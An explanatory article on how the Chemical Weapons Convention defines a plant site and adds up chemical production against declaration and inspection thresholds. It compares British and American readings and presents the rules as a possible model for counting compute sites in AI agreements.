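# How the Chemical Weapons Convention adds up production at a plant site, and whether a compute site could be defined the same way

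## What the Convention requires chemical sites to declare

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that bans chemical weapons, came into force on 29 April 1997 and has 193 member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries it out. The OPCW's permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, receives declarations from governments and sends inspectors to check them.

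The United States had destroyed the last declared chemical weapons stockpile by July 2023, and most inspections now take place at industrial facilities, which accounted for 200 of the 229 inspections that OPCW (2025) reports for 2024. These inspections are based on each member state's duty to declare every plant site whose yearly output of certain chemicals exceeds a set quantity. A plant site is, roughly, a group of neighbouring plants under one management.

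People who design agreements on artificial intelligence look at this rule because a limit on computing power must also specify whether to add up the chips in one building, on one campus or in all of a company's data centres. Governments and companies have worked with the Convention's site-level count, despite its defects, for almost three decades.

### Why peaceful factories have to report

In Article I of OPCW's consolidated treaty text, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, each state undertakes never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. Article II defines chemical weapons to include all toxic chemicals and their precursors (the substances that react to form them), unless they are meant for a use that the treaty permits and their kind and amount suit that use. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection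 against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

Under this definition, whether a chemical counts as a weapon almost always depends on its intended use. For example, a tonne of solvent that an ink factory could lawfully hold is a chemical weapon if its owner intends to turn it into mustard gas.

Article VI relies on equipment, stocks and paperwork because inspectors can observe these but not intentions. States have the right to make and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes. In return, each state must ensure that toxic chemicals on its territory serve only those purposes, and must open the listed chemicals and the relevant facilities to verification. Some of these facilities make no listed chemicals. US regulators explained in the Federal Register (1999) that such facilities are included to identify plants capable of producing chemical warfare agents or their precursors.

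Article VI also requires the Secretariat to avoid undue intrusion into lawful chemical activity, and Article VIII allows the OPCW to request only the information it needs for its work. A threshold is a practical way to reconcile these limits with the need for declarations. A low threshold requires governments to collect data from thousands of small producers of little military interest, while a high one can let a useful quantity of some chemical go undeclared. The treaty's negotiators chose different thresholds for different chemicals.

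### From the company to The Hague

The Convention binds states, so a company's duty to report comes from national law. Article VII requires each state to adopt the necessary measures and to designate a National Authority, the office that deals with the OPCW for it. In practice, a company sends its figures to the National Authority, which compiles them and submits the state's declaration to the Technical Secretariat. In Britain, for example, a site that expects to make more than 30 tonnes of certain chemicals next year must declare this in advance. The UK government (2025) also requires a site that expects no declarable activity to say so explicitly.

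A country without such a law has no sure way to get the figures. OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference on the Middle East, lists 14 of the conference's 24 states as having comprehensive laws to implement the Convention, five as having partial laws and five as having none. Two of the five states with no laws are not parties to the treaty.

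States report each calendar year's activities within 90 days of the year's end, by 31 March. For listed chemicals, they also report the activities they expect in the coming year, 60 or 90 days before it begins, depending on the list. For plants that make only unlisted chemicals, states report only on the past year.

Many states submit their annual declarations late. According to OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), 76 states reported on 2024 by the deadline, including seven that had nothing to declare. A year later, 101 had reported. Kuwait's declaration for 2024 arrived on 30 March 2026, one day before its declaration for 2025 was due. For 2025, 72 states met the deadline. Any worldwide count of sites therefore depends on late declarations as well as on the accuracy of what companies report.

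States submit confidential declarations through a secure electronic channel or through an official representative. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2013), which the Secretariat last revised in 2022, covers details such as file formats and the colour of the paper (never red, because the scanner cannot process it). The handbook summarises the treaty's requirements for National Authorities but is not binding, and where the two differ, the treaty governs.

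### The chemicals

The Convention's three lists, called Schedules, rank chemicals roughly by risk and commercial use.

Schedule 1 lists chemicals with little or no peaceful use that states have developed or used mainly as weapons, such as ricin, the poison in castor beans. Schedule 2 lists chemicals that can be used to make weapons but have some legitimate uses, though industry does not make them in large commercial quantities. Thiodiglycol, a solvent in some ballpoint-pen inks, is on Schedule 2 because one reaction can turn it into mustard gas. Schedule 3 chemicals have significant legitimate uses, and industry makes them in large commercial quantities. Triethanolamine, for example, is an ingredient of many shampoos and creams, but it can also serve as a precursor of a nitrogen mustard.

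Discrete organic chemicals, or DOCs, are a far larger class than the scheduled chemicals. A DOC is any identifiable carbon compound, with a few exceptions. India's National Authority, NACWC, lists these as pure hydrocarbons, explosives, metal carbonates, and the oxides and sulfides of carbon. Acetone, used as nail-polish remover, is a DOC. From here on, "DOC" means one that is on none of the three Schedules.

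Within this class the Convention singles out PSF-chemicals, the unscheduled DOCs that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. Saccharin, the sweetener, is one because its molecule contains a sulfur atom. Sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, VX contains phosphorus and sulfur, and mustard gas contains sulfur, so a plant that routinely handles these elements has some of the equipment and experience a weapons maker would want, even if its own products are harmless. The OPCW calls a plant site declared for making DOCs, including PSF-chemicals, an "other chemical production facility", or OCPF.

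### The thresholds

The Convention describes chemical works at three levels, each inside the next. A unit is the equipment needed to produce, process or consume a chemical. A plant is a relatively self-contained area, structure or building with one or more units. A plant site is one or more plants integrated locally under one operational control, including their common infrastructure.

Each kind of chemical has two threshold quantities. The state must declare a plant site that exceeds the declaration threshold, and the OPCW can carry out routine inspections at a site that exceeds the verification threshold. Both thresholds are in the Verification Annex, which contains the Convention's detailed rules. Part VII covers Schedule 2 chemicals, Part VIII covers Schedule 3 and Part IX covers the rest.

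| Chemical | Activity that counts | Declare above (per year) | Open to routine inspection above (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, part A, marked with an asterisk | Production, processing or consumption | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, part A, all others | Production, processing or consumption | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | Production, processing or consumption | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
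| Schedule 3 | Production | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled DOCs | Production by synthesis | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| A single PSF-chemical | Production by synthesis | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

Schedule 2 has three rows because its chemicals differ so much in danger. Part A lists toxic chemicals and part B lists precursors. The asterisk marks the incapacitating agent BZ, for which one kilogram is enough to trigger a declaration. Schedule 1 is not in the table because it has its own regime. Article VI places its chemicals under specific prohibitions and their facilities under systematic inspection.

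NACWC's *Thresholds* says the inspection thresholds are "generally 10 times" the declaration thresholds, but this is true only for Schedule 2. For Schedule 3 and PSF-chemicals, the inspection threshold is less than seven times the declaration threshold. For DOCs as a class, the two thresholds are the same, so a site that must declare on that basis is also open to inspection.

The activity listed in the table's second column can matter as much as the quantity. Article II defines production as forming a chemical through reaction, processing as a physical step such as mixing or purifying, and consumption as converting a chemical into another one. An ink maker that blends two tonnes of thiodiglycol a year into its product is processing a Schedule 2 chemical, so its site is declarable. A shampoo maker can blend far more triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical, without declaring anything, because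 only sites that produce Schedule 3 chemicals are declarable.

### Why a threshold needs a counting unit

Whether a site reaches the 200-tonne threshold for DOCs depends on which plants are counted together. Suppose that a company has three plants behind one fence, each making 90 tonnes of acetone a year. Each plant is well below the threshold, but together they make 270 tonnes, so the state must declare the site. Now suppose that the third plant belongs to a different company with its own management. The first company's site then makes only 180 tonnes and falls below the threshold, although the three plants are in the same place and produce as much as before.

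Where to draw the boundary of a site and whether to add up the production inside it are separate decisions. The Convention defines a plant site but does not always add up what the site makes. In its summary of the rules, NACWC describes the 200-tonne threshold for DOCs as an aggregate for the plant site, but the 30-tonne threshold for PSF-chemicals as a quantity of one individual chemical in one or more plants. The first threshold requires a site-wide sum, while the second applies to each plant separately. For the scheduled chemicals, states have read similar wording in different ways.

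The 30-tonne threshold for PSF-chemicals also applies to each chemical separately. A plant that makes 25 tonnes of saccharin and 25 tonnes of another sulfur compound has not passed it, even though it has made 50 tonnes of PSF-chemicals in total. Both amounts still count towards the site's 200-tonne threshold for DOCs.

States also declare yearly national totals for each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical, called aggregate national data, alongside the declarations for particular sites. India's guidance sets the national declaration thresholds for Schedule 2 chemicals at the same 1 kg, 100 kg and 1 tonne that apply to plant sites, as the NACWC table shows. Under that approach, a country with two distant factories that each make 0.8 tonnes of a part B chemical would include 1.6 tonnes in its national total but would not declare either factory as a site.

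### How many sites there are

At the end of 2024 the OPCW counted 5,502 declarable facilities, of which 5,072 were above the threshold for inspection. Eighty states had declared at least one facility. The OPCW report lists 28 Schedule 1 facilities, all inspectable; 457 Schedule 2 plant sites, 229 of them inspectable; 400 Schedule 3 plant sites, 374 of them inspectable; and 4,617 OCPFs, 4,441 of them inspectable. Some plant sites fall under more than one of these regimes, so the number of distinct places may be lower than the total.

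Half of the Schedule 2 sites are exempt from routine inspection because the inspection threshold is ten times the declaration threshold. Only 176 of the OCPFs, about 4 per cent, are exempt. Presumably, each has at least one plant that makes between 30 and 200 tonnes of a PSF-chemical, while the site as a whole makes no more than 200 tonnes of DOCs.

OCPFs make up 84 per cent of all declared facilities. In India, NACWC's yearly figures show 360 OCPFs in 2007 and 602 in 2023, when the country had 680 declared facilities in total. The site-wide sum for DOCs matters because it applies to the category that contains most of the places an inspector might visit.

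These counts come from states' declarations, which contain mistakes. In 2024 inspectors visited 137 OCPFs and found that three were not inspectable and had been listed because of errors in the declarations. At that rate, nearly a hundred of the OCPFs listed as inspectable would be there by mistake, though three cases are too few for a reliable estimate. Sites that should have been declared but weren't are harder to count, because the OPCW selects sites for routine inspection only from those declared.

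## Deciding where a plant site begins and ends

A company has to know which plants belong to a site before it can add up the site's production. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (the Verification Annex) defines a plant site in Part I, paragraph 6, as "the local integration of one or more plants, with any intermediate administrative levels", under "one operational control", and gives eight examples of the common infrastructure that a site includes. The definition applies to all industrial declarations under Article VI, so a state should use the same boundary for a site's Schedule 3 chemicals and its discrete organic chemicals (DOCs).

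According to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, the treaty's annexes are as binding on states as its articles. Most of the practical advice on applying the definition comes from the OPCW's Declarations Handbook, which is non-binding and allows for states' own laws on declarations.

### Two operators inside one fence

Suppose a company called North runs three chemical plants, A, B and C, each in its own building. North also runs a boiler house that supplies steam, a waste-treatment works, a laboratory, a warehouse and an office block. One fence surrounds all of this. A second company, South, runs plant D inside the same fence. South's managers decide what D makes and when, and South's staff operate it from D's own control room. South buys its steam from North's boiler house and pays North to treat its waste.

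Under the Convention, the four plants would normally belong to two plant sites, one made up of A, B, C and North's other buildings, and the other of D alone. North and South are neighbours and share infrastructure, so a visitor would probably see one factory, but no single management runs all four plants.

### How close the plants must be

The words "local integration" prevent a state from treating all of a company's plants across the country as one site. The OPCW assumes this when it advises a company with several plant sites in one state to name each site with the company's name followed by the location. Similarly, if a plant makes a Schedule 3 chemical and sends it to another industrial facility, the state uses the OPCW's code for transfers to other industry, even if the same company operates both facilities.

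The treaty sets no maximum distance between plants that count as "local". Two plants 300 metres apart are local on any reading, and two plants 30 kilometres apart are hard to describe that way, but the cases in between are unclear. The annex does not define "integration" either, though the word suggests a working connection as well as closeness, such as a pipe that carries one plant's product to the next or a maintenance crew that serves both.

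A public road between plant C and North's other plants would raise the question of whether C belongs to the same site, because the definition does not mention roads, rivers or railways. If pipes cross the road on a bridge and one manager runs both sides, the plants fit the definition of a single site well. If C is several kilometres down the road and has its own boilers, offices and staff, North could reasonably call it a second site. The state has to judge the cases in between, and two states could reach different answers about the same layout without either breaking the treaty.

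The definition of a plant site does not mention a fence, so a fence does not determine where the site ends. The Chemical Weapons Convention calls the outer boundary of a declared facility the "declared perimeter". This term appears among the terms for challenge inspections, which one state requests at a location in another. For those inspections, a perimeter consists of geographic coordinates or a description on a map. But the declared perimeter is the edge of whatever the state has declared, so it can't help a state decide which plants to include.

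The ordinary declaration forms require even less. The OPCW asks for the site's street address and its precise location, which can be a latitude and longitude or a description such as the distance along the main road between two towns. These details identify a point but don't give the site's outline. North and South could give the same address and almost the same coordinates for their sites, and the forms would not show where one site ended and the other began.

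The phrase "one or more plants" means a single plant can be a plant site, as D is. "Any intermediate administrative levels" covers the layers of management at a large site, where plant managers may report to department heads, who report to a site director. North can put A and B in a solvents department and C in a pharmaceuticals department, and all three are still part of one plant site.

The phrase is less helpful when the departments are separate legal companies, such as two subsidiaries of one parent. A subsidiary may exist mainly on paper, with the site director running its plant, or it may run the plant itself. To tell these cases apart, a state has to look at who controls the plants.

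### Who runs the plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention does not define "operational control". The term ordinarily means the power to decide how a plant runs, including what it makes, when it starts and stops, and who works there. A company can have this power over a plant it does not own, and the definition of a plant site does not mention ownership.

The negotiators probably left out ownership deliberately, because they referred to it elsewhere when they wanted it to count. Article I, for example, requires each state to destroy chemical weapons that it "owns or possesses" or that are in any place under its jurisdiction or control. The U.S. government distinguishes ownership, a legal relationship to an object, from possession, a physical one, and from control, which is less well defined when it applies to objects.

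According to the U.S. government, the Convention's negotiators could not agree on whether a state "controls" a chemical agent developed by a company that it partly owns in another member state. They avoided the problem by applying control to places, because international law is clearer about who controls a place. They were discussing control by states rather than by factory managers, but a jointly owned plant presents a similar difficulty. If North and South each own half of plant D, ownership can't show which site D belongs to, so it is more useful to look at which company's managers run the plant.

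The OPCW's plant-site forms also give the operator priority over the owner. Each form has a field for the owner's name, but if another company operates the site, the state should enter that company instead. If the government runs the site, the state enters the department or agency in charge of operating it.

For Schedule 2 chemicals, the state fills in a further form for each declarable plant, with a similar field for the plant's operator. OPCW expects this name to match the one on the site form. If they differ, the state should explain why it has not declared the plant as part of a separate plant site. This is the handbook's most practical test of the boundary. Suppose D handled a Schedule 2 chemical and the state declared it as part of North's site. The site form would name North and the plant form would name South, so the state should explain the difference to the Secretariat.

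A plant with a different operator can sometimes stay within the site, because the state only has to explain the mismatch. Contract operation is a likely case. Suppose North owns plant B but pays a contractor to staff it. If North still decides what B makes and can order it to stop, North has a good claim to operational control. If the contractor makes those decisions, B looks like the contractor's own site. The guidance on the form does not list the facts that would make an explanation adequate, so each state has to judge for itself.

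This test cannot be applied to OCPFs, which are most of the declared sites. The state submits one shorter form for each OCPF site, with fields for the site's operator and the approximate number of plants, but none for the operator of each plant. If a state wrongly included D in North's OCPF declaration, it would report four plants instead of three, and the Secretariat could not tell from the form that another company ran the fourth.

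### Shared steam, laboratories and waste treatment

The Convention gives eight examples of common infrastructure: offices, repair shops, a medical centre, utilities, a central analytical laboratory, research laboratories, a central area for treating effluent and waste, and warehouses. The words "such as" introduce the list, so a plant site need not have all eight.

It is less clear whether plants have to share infrastructure to form one site. The wording suggests that they don't, because "includes" common infrastructure seems to describe what else belongs to the site once the plants qualify. The definition also covers a single plant like D, which has no second plant under South's control to share anything with, so sharing between plants can't be a general requirement.

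The argument for a stricter reading, which requires plants to share services, is that "integration" must add something to "local" and shared services are the most obvious candidate. Two neighbouring plants with the same operator but separate boilers, laboratories and offices would then be two sites, while the looser reading allows them to be a single site if one management runs them together. The looser reading fits the text better. Under it, shared infrastructure is good evidence of integration but not a requirement.

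On either reading, sharing infrastructure is not enough to make two sites one. Operational control is a separate requirement, and South can buy steam from North without putting D under North's management. The boiler house and the waste-treatment works belong to North's site because North runs them.

The waste contract could still require North to declare a chemical that only South uses in its business. Under a 1997 decision by member states, a site must declare a Schedule 2 chemical that it consumes in a waste-treatment system if the amount exceeds the threshold. This might apply to North if D's waste contained enough of such a chemical and North's works converted it into something else. Such cases are probably rare, because OPCW notes that states do not have to declare mixtures containing 30 per cent or less of a Schedule 2 part B chemical, and much factory waste is more dilute than that.

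### Industrial parks

In an industrial park, a dozen companies may be in South's position. A park company may own the land and the fence and supply everyone with steam, waste treatment and a fire service, while each tenant runs its own plant. Under the definition, each operator then has its own plant site, however much the tenants share and even though the park company owns the land.

A tenant may run two plants at opposite ends of the park, with other companies' plants in between. The definition does not require a site to be one continuous piece of land, so the two plants can form one site if the tenant runs them together and they are close enough to count as local. The state must also decide whether the park company has a plant site of its own. It has one only if it runs at least one plant, and a plant must contain equipment for producing, processing or consuming a chemical. Offices and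 a gatehouse do not qualify as plants, but a waste-treatment works that breaks chemicals down might.

The same reasoning applies to changes to the North and South example. The table gives the most natural reading of the definition in each case. These readings are not OPCW rulings.

| Change to the example | Who runs plant D | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| None | South | Two sites |
| South builds its own boiler and waste treatment | South | Two sites |
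| North buys D, but South's managers still run it | South | Two sites |
| South keeps D, but hires North to run it | North | One site with four plants |
| One parent buys both companies and keeps their managements separate | South | Probably two sites |
| One parent buys both companies and appoints a single site director | The joint management | Probably one site |
| A public road separates C from A and B | South | Two sites if C is still integrated with A and B; otherwise three |

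In the third row, North buys D, but the sites stay the same because D's operator does not change. In the fourth row, D joins North's site because D's operator changes, even though its owner does not.

### Telling a plant from a unit

The annex gives everyday equivalents for its three levels: "works" or "factory" for a plant site, "production facility" or "workshop" for a plant, and "production unit" or "process unit" for a unit. A reactor with its feed tank, pumps and condenser would be a unit.

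A plant must be "relatively self-contained", and it includes its units and some supporting infrastructure, such as a small office, storage for raw materials and products, waste handling, a control laboratory, first aid, and records of the declared chemicals that move through the site. The list for a plant site is similar but on a larger scale, and it also includes utilities and repair shops. Because a plant doesn't need its own utilities, D can buy its steam from North and still be self-contained enough to count as a plant.

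Buildings with several sets of equipment are the difficult cases, and the OPCW generally advises treating such a building as one plant with several units. But one plant can also consist of several integrated buildings or structures, so a state can't count its plants by counting buildings. If North installed three production lines in A's building, A would normally remain one plant. If A's process began in one building and finished in another, with pipes between them, A could still be one plant.

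The OPCW says that confusion over the number of plants is one of the most common problems in OCPF declarations. It admits that plants and units can be hard to distinguish and that companies may not use the words as the treaty defines them. Engineers may call each production line a plant, for example. The declaration form requires only an approximate number, which allows for some of this confusion. The number includes every plant that made DOCs during the year, even one that the company had dismantled by December.

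The distinction can determine whether a site is declarable at all, because the 30-tonne threshold for PSF-chemicals applies to each plant. A small site might have two reactors, each making 20 tonnes a year of the same sulfur compound and nothing else. If both reactors are in one building, they are normally units of a single plant, which makes 40 tonnes a year and exceeds the threshold. If they are in separate buildings, each with its own control room and stores, they are probably two plants, and neither exceeds it. If the buildings share a control room and are connected by pipes, the state could still treat them as one plant.

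The boundary between plants can also change how a state classifies an activity. If a plant makes a Schedule 2 chemical and then purifies it, the purification is part of production, and the state does not declare it separately. If another plant does the purification, even one next door, the state should treat it as processing. The OPCW applies this rule to national totals for Schedule 2 chemicals as well as to declarations of individual sites.

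### The wording in the negotiations

The definition of a plant site was complete by 22 June 1992, when the chairman of the chemical weapons committee at the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, circulated a full draft of the treaty. The Conference's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992) defines a unit in the same words as the final treaty, and a plant site in the same words too, including the eight examples of infrastructure.

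The negotiators revised other entries in the same list of definitions after June. They combined the separate entries for "organic chemical" and "discrete organic chemical", removed the entry for routine inspections, and broadened the definition of a challenge inspection to cover places under a state's control outside its territory. They could also have added a distance or ownership test to the definition of a plant site, but they didn't. A draft treaty contains no commentary, so we can't tell from the text whether they considered such a test and rejected it.

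A grammatical slip in the draft's definition of a plant suggests that parts of the paragraph are older than the rest. The Conference on Disarmament text refers to records of "declared chemicals and its feedstock", where the final treaty has "their feedstock". An earlier version may have referred to a single declared chemical, and someone may have later made "chemical" plural without changing "its".

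### Site codes, mergers and demergers

A site's boundary can change when companies buy, sell or reorganise plants, so the Secretariat needs a way to recognise sites it already knows. The OPCW recommends that each state give every plant site a unique code and keep using it even if the site's owner changes. If the code does change, the state should give the old one and explain the reason in writing, including any merger or demerger. Without this information, the Secretariat may mistake the site for a new one and send inspectors there unnecessarily.

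If North took over running D, the two sites would normally merge. The state could keep North's code, report four plants under it, and explain what happened to South's code. If North later handed C to a third company that ran it independently, C would become a new site and need its own code. But if investors bought North and left its managers in charge of A, B and C, the site would keep its boundary and its code.

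Codes also connect the different declarations for one site. A site that makes a Schedule 3 chemical and DOCs is a "mixed plant site", which the state must declare under both sets of rules. OPCW strongly recommends using the same code in both declarations. A state that uses different codes should supply a table or comment linking them, because otherwise the Secretariat could mistake one site for two when it plans inspections.

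The Secretariat can go months without learning that a site has a new operator. States must report certain changes in planned activity at Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 sites at least five days in advance, but the OPCW lets them wait until the next declaration to report changes to a site's name, operator or address. Declarations for these sites are due at the end of March and in early November, so the wait can last about seven months. For an OCPF, which has only the March declaration, it can last a year.

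The Secretariat can also keep listing an OCPF that no longer exists as a separate site. If a state submits no new form for an OCPF, the Secretariat keeps the old entry until the state asks for its removal. After a merger, D could remain on the list under South's name while North's entry also included it as a fourth plant. Most states prevent this by replacing their whole list every year, and these replacements cover 99 per cent of OCPFs on average.

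## Adding up production at the site

Once a state has decided which plants belong to a site, it has to work out whether the site makes enough to be declarable. The method depends on the chemical.

| Chemical | Add together different plants? | Add together different chemicals? |
|---|---|---|
| Unscheduled DOCs, against 200 tonnes | Yes | Yes |
| PSF-chemicals, against 30 tonnes | No | No |
| Schedule 2 | Yes in Britain, no in the United States | No |
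| Schedule 3 | Yes in Britain, though the treaty's wording allows either | No |

The table covers only the test of whether a state must declare the site. Slightly different rules apply to the quantities the state then reports.

### The 200-tonne total for DOCs

North's site consists of plants A, B and C. Suppose that in one year A makes 120 tonnes of a DOC and pipes all of it to B, which turns it into 100 tonnes of another DOC. Plant C makes 28 tonnes of one PSF-chemical and 25 tonnes of another. None of the four chemicals is on a Schedule, and the two made by A and B contain no phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine.

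The site's total is 120 + 100 + 28 + 25 = 273 tonnes. This is more than 200 tonnes, so the state must declare the site. Plant D's output does not count, because South runs it.

C's 53 tonnes belong in the total because PSF-chemicals are a kind of DOC. According to the OPCW, some companies and National Authorities have missed this and left them out. The mistake would reduce North's total to 220 tonnes, which is still declarable. But a company that made 180 tonnes of acetone and 25 tonnes of saccharin at one site would wrongly conclude that the site was below the threshold.

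Only synthesis counts towards the total, so a company that buys the active ingredients of a pesticide and mixes them has nothing to add. Companies count only the weight of the chemical itself, so 12 tonnes of a 65 per cent solution count as 7.8 tonnes.

Whether a chemical counts can also depend on how it is made. In its *Annual past electronic declaration for discrete organic chemicals (DOC) and PSF-chemicals* (2025), the UK government tells companies to count ethanol made from ethene but not ethanol from fermentation, because it does not treat biologically produced chemicals as DOCs. For scheduled chemicals, by contrast, the Convention's member states decided in 1997 that production includes biological routes.

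Plastics are another exception. Polymers (long chains of repeating units) and oligomers (short chains) are not DOCs, but the monomers used to build them usually are. A factory that sells only plastic may therefore have to declare the monomer it makes to produce that plastic. The member states have not agreed on where oligomers begin, but the OPCW recommends treating molecules with three or more repeating units as oligomers in most cases.

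### Chemicals that one plant makes and another uses

The exclusion of polymers comes from decision C-I/DEC.39, which the first Conference of the States Parties, the meeting of all member states, adopted on 16 May 1997. The decision also sets out how to calculate the 200-tonne total, as OPCW explains in its handbook:

- If a plant makes two or more DOCs, the site adds them together.
- If a process has several steps, the site counts only the final product. If the final product is not a DOC, the site counts the last intermediate (a chemical made along the way) that is one.
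- If one plant makes an intermediate that is a DOC and another plant on the site turns it into a second DOC, the site counts both.

The British guidance makes clear that the rule for multistep processes applies within a single plant.

North's total of 273 tonnes depends on the third rule, which counts both A's 120 tonnes and B's 100 tonnes. If A and B were a single plant, the second rule would apply instead, and A's chemical would be an intermediate that does not count. The total would be 100 + 28 + 25 = 153 tonnes, and North would have nothing to declare, even with the same equipment, workers and products.

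The 200-tonne total therefore depends on where the boundaries between plants are drawn, as well as on how much the site produces. If a pipe connects A to B and one control room serves both, North would have a reasonable case for the lower figure.

The total measures how much the plants synthesise rather than how much the site sells, so it counts the same material twice. It includes A's 120 tonnes, although B uses them all and only 153 tonnes of DOCs leave North's site in a year. This is probably because the declarations are meant to identify plants that could make chemical weapons or their precursors, and a plant that can synthesise a DOC by itself has that potential whether or not its product is sold.

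The UK government works through five cases in which a company isolates an intermediate instead of using it immediately:

- If the company stores the intermediate in a warehouse on the site and later returns it to the same plant, only the final DOC counts.
- If the company does this but the intermediate is still in storage at the end of the year, and the company then decides to sell it, its production does not count, because the company made it in one year and sold it in another.
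- If the intermediate goes to a different plant on the site, which makes another DOC from it, both count.
- If the company stores the intermediate off the site, it counts even if the company later returns it to the same plant.
- If the company draws off some of the intermediate from a holding tank and sells it, only the amount sold counts.

According to the guidance, the rule on off-site storage exists because inspectors cannot check material kept elsewhere. The guidance defines "off-site" broadly, to include a warehouse inside the site's perimeter if another company controls it, and any detached part of the declared site. The second example confirms that a plant site can consist of separate pieces of land, at least in Britain.

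Applying these rules to North gives the following totals, in tonnes.

| Change to North's production | A and B are two plants | A and B are one plant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 273 | 153 |
| A makes another 50 tonnes and sells it | 323 | 203 |
| North stores A's chemical off the site before B uses it | 273 | 273 |
| B turns A's chemical into a polymer | 173 | 173 |

In the second row, the sale takes the site over the threshold even if A and B are one plant. In the last row, B's polymer is not a DOC, so A's 120 tonnes count once whether A and B are one plant or two. Adding C's 53 tonnes brings the total to 173 tonnes, which is below the threshold, so the site is not declarable.

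### PSF-chemicals

The OPCW calls a plant that exceeds the 30-tonne threshold a PSF-plant, and one such plant is enough to make a site declarable.

Plant C is not a PSF-plant, because neither the 28 tonnes of its first chemical nor the 25 tonnes of its second exceeds the threshold. Output from other plants makes no difference. If B also made 28 tonnes of C's first chemical, the site would make 56 tonnes of it and still have no PSF-plant.

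North has to declare its site anyway because of the 273 tonnes. On the British form, C counts as one of three DOC plants, and its 53 tonnes are part of the site's total, but the number of PSF-plants is zero. A reader of that entry could not tell that the site makes any PSF-chemicals.

Once a plant has passed the test, the UK government adds together the tonnages of the plant's PSF-chemicals. If C made 35 tonnes of the first chemical and 25 tonnes of the second, it would be a PSF-plant because of the 35 tonnes alone, but North would use the full 60 tonnes to select C's production range on the form. For the 200-tonne inspection threshold, North reports whether any one plant made more than 200 tonnes of an individual PSF-chemical.

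### Hydrocarbons and explosives

India's National Authority lists hydrocarbons and explosives as exceptions to the class of DOCs. This shorthand is useful but can give the wrong total, because the OPCW treats these chemicals as DOCs if they fit the general definition. The Convention exempts only plant sites that make nothing but hydrocarbons or explosives.

A site that makes 100,000 tonnes of toluene a year, and no other DOC, is exempt because toluene contains only carbon and hydrogen. If the company adds a plant that synthesises one tonne of acetone, the site loses its exemption and its total goes from zero to 100,001 tonnes, because the toluene then counts too.

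The company must also count the toluene plants when it declares its number of plants. The OPCW has found that some companies or National Authorities declared the wrong number of plants or the wrong production range because they believed that hydrocarbons and explosives never count.

Under the same rule, if A's intermediate at North were a hydrocarbon, its 120 tonnes would still count, because B and C make other DOCs.

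### Two readings of the rule for scheduled chemicals

The Convention requires a state to declare a plant site that comprises "one or more plants which produced" more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical. The rule for Schedule 2 has the same structure but also covers processing and consumption. Neither rule makes clear whether one plant must exceed the threshold by itself or several plants can exceed it together.

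Britain adds up production across all the plants on a site. The UK government's *Annual past electronic declaration for Schedule 2 chemicals* (2025) gives the example of three plants on one site that make 50, 30 and 45 kg of a Schedule 2 part A chemical with a threshold of 100 kg. No plant reaches 100 kg, but the site makes 125 kg, so the company must submit a declaration with a separate record for each plant. If the plants made 20, 25 and 15 kg, the total would be 60 kg and the company would submit nothing.

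The UK government's *Annual past electronic declaration for Schedule 3 chemicals* (2025) has a similar example, with plants that make 20, 5 and 15 tonnes. The total of 40 tonnes exceeds the 30-tonne threshold, so the company must declare all three plants.

The United States counts each plant separately, at least for Schedule 2. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that collects these declarations, tells companies in *The Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook* (2025) that they must file a declaration if "at least one plant" exceeds the threshold for an individual Schedule 2 chemical. An American site with the same three plants as the first British example would not have to declare its 125 kg.

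The American reading fits the wording better. The Convention uses the same phrase, "one or more plants which produced", for PSF-chemicals, where it clearly refers to each plant separately, because a PSF-plant is a single plant that made more than 30 tonnes. Britain reads the phrase this way for PSF-chemicals but not for the Schedules. So three British plants that make 20, 5 and 15 tonnes of the same Schedule 3 chemical are declarable, while three that make the same amounts of a PSF-chemical are not, unless the site also makes more than 200 tonnes of DOCs.

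The British guidance isn't fully consistent about the Schedules either. Its Schedule 2 notes define a Schedule 3 plant as one that made more than 30 tonnes, which is the per-plant reading. Both sets of notes also tell companies to include output from "non-declarable plants" in a site's figure, but in the British examples every plant that makes the chemical becomes declarable once the site's total exceeds the threshold.

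The British reading arguably serves the treaty's purpose better. A site with 125 kg of a toxic chemical poses much the same risk whether it made the chemical in one building or three. States may also collect more information than the treaty requires, so Britain breaks no rule if its reading is too strict. But if the American reading is too lenient, some sites that should be on the OPCW's list are missing from it.

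Part VIII of the Verification Annex sets the threshold for inspecting Schedule 3 sites at 200 tonnes "aggregate" of any Schedule 3 chemical, but does not use that word for the 30-tonne declaration threshold. One could argue that the negotiators wrote "aggregate" only where they wanted a sum, so each plant counts separately toward the declaration threshold.

However, under this combination, a site could exceed the inspection threshold without being subject to routine inspection. For example, eight plants that each made 28 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical would together make 224 tonnes, which is above the threshold. But no plant would exceed 30 tonnes, so the state would not have to declare the site, and the OPCW carries out routine inspections only at declared sites. Adding up the plants' production for both thresholds avoids this problem.

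"Aggregate" might also mean adding different Schedule 3 chemicals together. Britain counts each chemical separately, since sites state on its form whether they made more than 200 tonnes of "a Schedule 3 chemical".

Parts of the OPCW handbook support each reading. Under its notes on the form for the past year, a Schedule 2 chemical is declarable if activity exceeded the threshold "in one or more plants at the plant site". The notes on the form for the coming year use only "at the plant site", which fits a site-wide total better. Elsewhere the handbook leans towards the per-plant reading. For example, it requires a state to report an additional planned activity when an undeclared plant starts to handle a Schedule 2 chemical above the threshold.

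The handbook also lists seven decisions and explanations, on subjects such as waste disposal and packaging, that affect whether a Schedule 2 site must be declared. None of them settles which of the two readings is correct. The member states may have reached an agreement elsewhere, but Britain and the United States were still giving companies different instructions in 2025.

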